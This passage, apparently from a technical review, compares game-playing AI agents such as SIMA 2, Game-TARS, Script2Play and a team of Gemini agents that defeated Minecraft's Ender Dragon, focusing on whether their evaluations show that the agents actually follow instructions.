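Holding a key counts for less than two separate actions, no matter how long the player holds it. With this change, the model's accuracy at predicting recorded actions fell from 59% to 47%, but its accuracy on steps where the action changed rose from 12% to 39%. Its success in Minecraft combat also rose, from 14.5% to 22.2%. DeepMind's earlier agents also played better despite predicting recorded actions less accurately.

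The researchers also shuffled the controls. In a given recording, they might replace every W with X and state in the prompt that X means "move forward". The model then needs the prompt to work out which key to press, because the image no longer shows it. If eight keys were equally likely, the prompt would provide 3 bits of information about the right one. Shuffling strongly encourages the model to use text, but only to find out which key performs an action. The player's goal may still be obvious from the scene without the text.

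Game-TARS's reasoning data is also better than SIMA 2's bridge data in one respect, because players spoke their thoughts aloud during play and nobody had to reconstruct them afterwards. The researchers then looked for steps where the model predicted the wrong action from the images and earlier actions alone. They had the model write a thought for each of these steps and kept the thought only if the model then predicted the player's action. A thought that passes this test usually adds information missing from the images, though a lucky guess can also pass.

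Adding 200 billion tokens of data from other games to Game-TARS's training raised its success rate in Minecraft from 42% to 65%. As with SIMA 1, this increased both the variety and the amount of data. Game-TARS's best scores beat those of first-time human players in two of four browser games it had not seen, although the games paused while it computed its moves. It also did well in the shooter Doom. These games have built-in goals, such as winning a race or surviving, so they test transfer but not instruction following.

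The Minecraft evaluation used more than 800 tasks, each with its own instruction and starting environment. The test is broad, but an agent may be able to infer the task from an environment prepared for it. None of the reported experiments changes the goal while keeping the environment the same.

### Two instructions for every scene

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), at Roblox and Pennsylvania State University, built that kind of change into their training data. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, they had an AI coding agent write 41 small Roblox games and a scripted player for each. The script reads the exact positions of objects from the game's code but acts through the keyboard and mouse. Their agent, Script2Play, learned by copying 150 hours of scripted play in these games and in Minecraft, without any recordings of human play.

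The Roblox tasks come in pairs that share a scene but differ in the target. In one pair, the instruction is to shoot either all the red targets or all the blue ones. If both versions are equally common, a policy that ignores the instruction can be right at most half the time. The researchers also sent the scripted player after the wrong target, and kept a game only if the player nearly always failed.

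This procedure ensures that the tasks require the instruction, but it does not measure whether the trained agent uses it. Liu and colleagues do not report how often Script2Play shoots blue targets when told to shoot red ones. They could measure this with little extra work, since their programs already detect a wrong target.

Script2Play completed 69.6% of the Minecraft tasks in OpenHA, and Game-TARS completed 64.5%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, completed 82.7%, so a good score on such tasks no longer requires specialised game training. In five games built with an engine that was not in its game training, Script2Play averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best agent trained on human play scored 0.36. NitroGen scored 0.06, but it could not read the instructions.

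In another experiment relevant to hindsight labels, Liu and colleagues trained one model on 8.7 hours of human Minecraft play and another on 8.7 hours of scripted play, with the same amount of data for each task. The human clips were labeled afterward with events that happened in them, while the script received its task before it acted. On tasks absent from training, the model trained on scripted play succeeded 53% of the time, and the model trained on human play succeeded 35% of the time. Training on 40 hours of human play raised the lower score only to 41%. Receiving the task before acting may explain part of this gap, but the script also plays more efficiently than people do, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

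The researchers also tested which skills transfer by training agents on different groups of Roblox games. An agent trained only on dodging games scored 0.74 in a new survival game. When they added running and jumping games, its score dropped to 0.43 because it kept moving forward and fell sooner. When they added combat games instead, the share of dodging data shrank just as much, but the score rose to 0.81, so the drop came from a habit learned in the running games rather than from the smaller share of dodging data.

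### Scoring that catches extra actions

Another way to test instruction following is to penalise the agent for doing anything it was not asked to do. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this on CrafText, a benchmark with over 900 instructions. An attempt succeeds only if the agent achieves every goal in the instruction and triggers no other achievement. An agent that collects everything in sight would fail most tasks, even if it collected the right thing. This is stricter than the SIMA rules, which mostly catch extra actions after the task is complete or rely on human judges to notice them. Separate tests use reworded instructions and new combinations of goals.

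*GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark for game agents, uses the share of invalid actions as a proxy for instruction following. Invalid actions include pressing a forbidden key or failing to produce a command. An agent that takes only valid actions therefore gets a perfect score on this measure, whatever goal it pursues.

### Twenty-seven hours to defeat the Ender Dragon

In October 2026, DeepMind reported the longest pursuit of a single stated goal among these agents. Faldor and colleagues placed four Gemini 4 Argon agents in a new Minecraft world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The instructions contained no strategy and assigned no roles. The agents succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, during which they wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

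The Gemini agents acted through programs for the Mineflayer library rather than through the screen and keyboard. A program might move the agent to a location and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. After each program ran, the agent read the text output, such as its position, its inventory or an error message. Mineflayer identifies every block by name, including blocks hidden behind solid rock, and a plugin plans routes around obstacles. To mine iron, SIMA 2 has to recognise the ore in an image, steer towards it and aim, whereas the Gemini agents needed only the ore's name. The run therefore did not test visual grounding, and Faldor and colleagues agree that playing from the screen "remains much harder".

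The run is impressive evidence of pursuing a goal, because an agent that merely reacted to its surroundings would be unlikely to persist this long. The agents had to complete 13 major steps in order, from gathering wood to reaching the dragon's dimension, and the final fight took nearly 14 hours. The dragon killed them 69 times. About 21 hours into the run, one agent worked out that crystals on top of tall pillars kept healing the dragon, and that the team could reach them by stacking dirt. The agents destroyed all ten crystals over the next several hours.

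But the run does not show that a different instruction would have produced different behaviour. Defeating the dragon is the usual way to finish Minecraft, and Gemini had learned a great deal about the game in training, so agents told only to play might have chosen the same goal. To test this, researchers could instruct the agents to do something unusual in the same world, such as build a railway between two villages, and check whether they still collected the materials needed to reach the dragon. Faldor and colleagues describe only one run, played on Easy difficulty, which is too little to estimate how often the team would succeed.

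The paper mentions two earlier hobby projects that killed the dragon, both with more help. One gave a Claude model 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, and the other used a fixed world on Peaceful difficulty.

### The agents compared

SIMA 1 is the only agent in this table whose developers trained a matching agent without language. None of the developers report how often their agent does the usual thing in a scene when instructed to do something else.

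| Agent | Game data | Interface | Evidence of transfer | Test of the instruction's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 1 | Human play in nine environments | Screen, keyboard and mouse | About 90% of specialists' scores without training in the test environment | No-language agent did far worse |
| SIMA 2 | Human play in ten environments, then its own practice | Screen, keyboard and mouse | Some success in ASKA and Minecraft | Stricter scoring, but no no-language agent |
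| NitroGen | 40,000 hours of video, over 1,000 games | Screen and gamepad | Learns a new game better than from scratch | Impossible, as it accepts no language |
| Lumine | 1,731 hours of one game, partly labelled | Screen, keyboard and mouse | Hours-long missions in two new games | Four scenes with short and detailed instructions for the same goal |
| Game-TARS | Over 20,000 hours, more than 500 games | Screen, keyboard and mouse | Good scores in new browser games and Doom | None with a changed goal |
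| Script2Play | 150 hours of scripted play in Roblox and Minecraft | Screen, keyboard and mouse | Highest average among the agents compared in five new games | Paired goals in training, but no score for switching them |
| Gemini 4 team | No game-specific training for the run | Programs and text | Not tested, as Gemini already knew Minecraft | One goal, one run |
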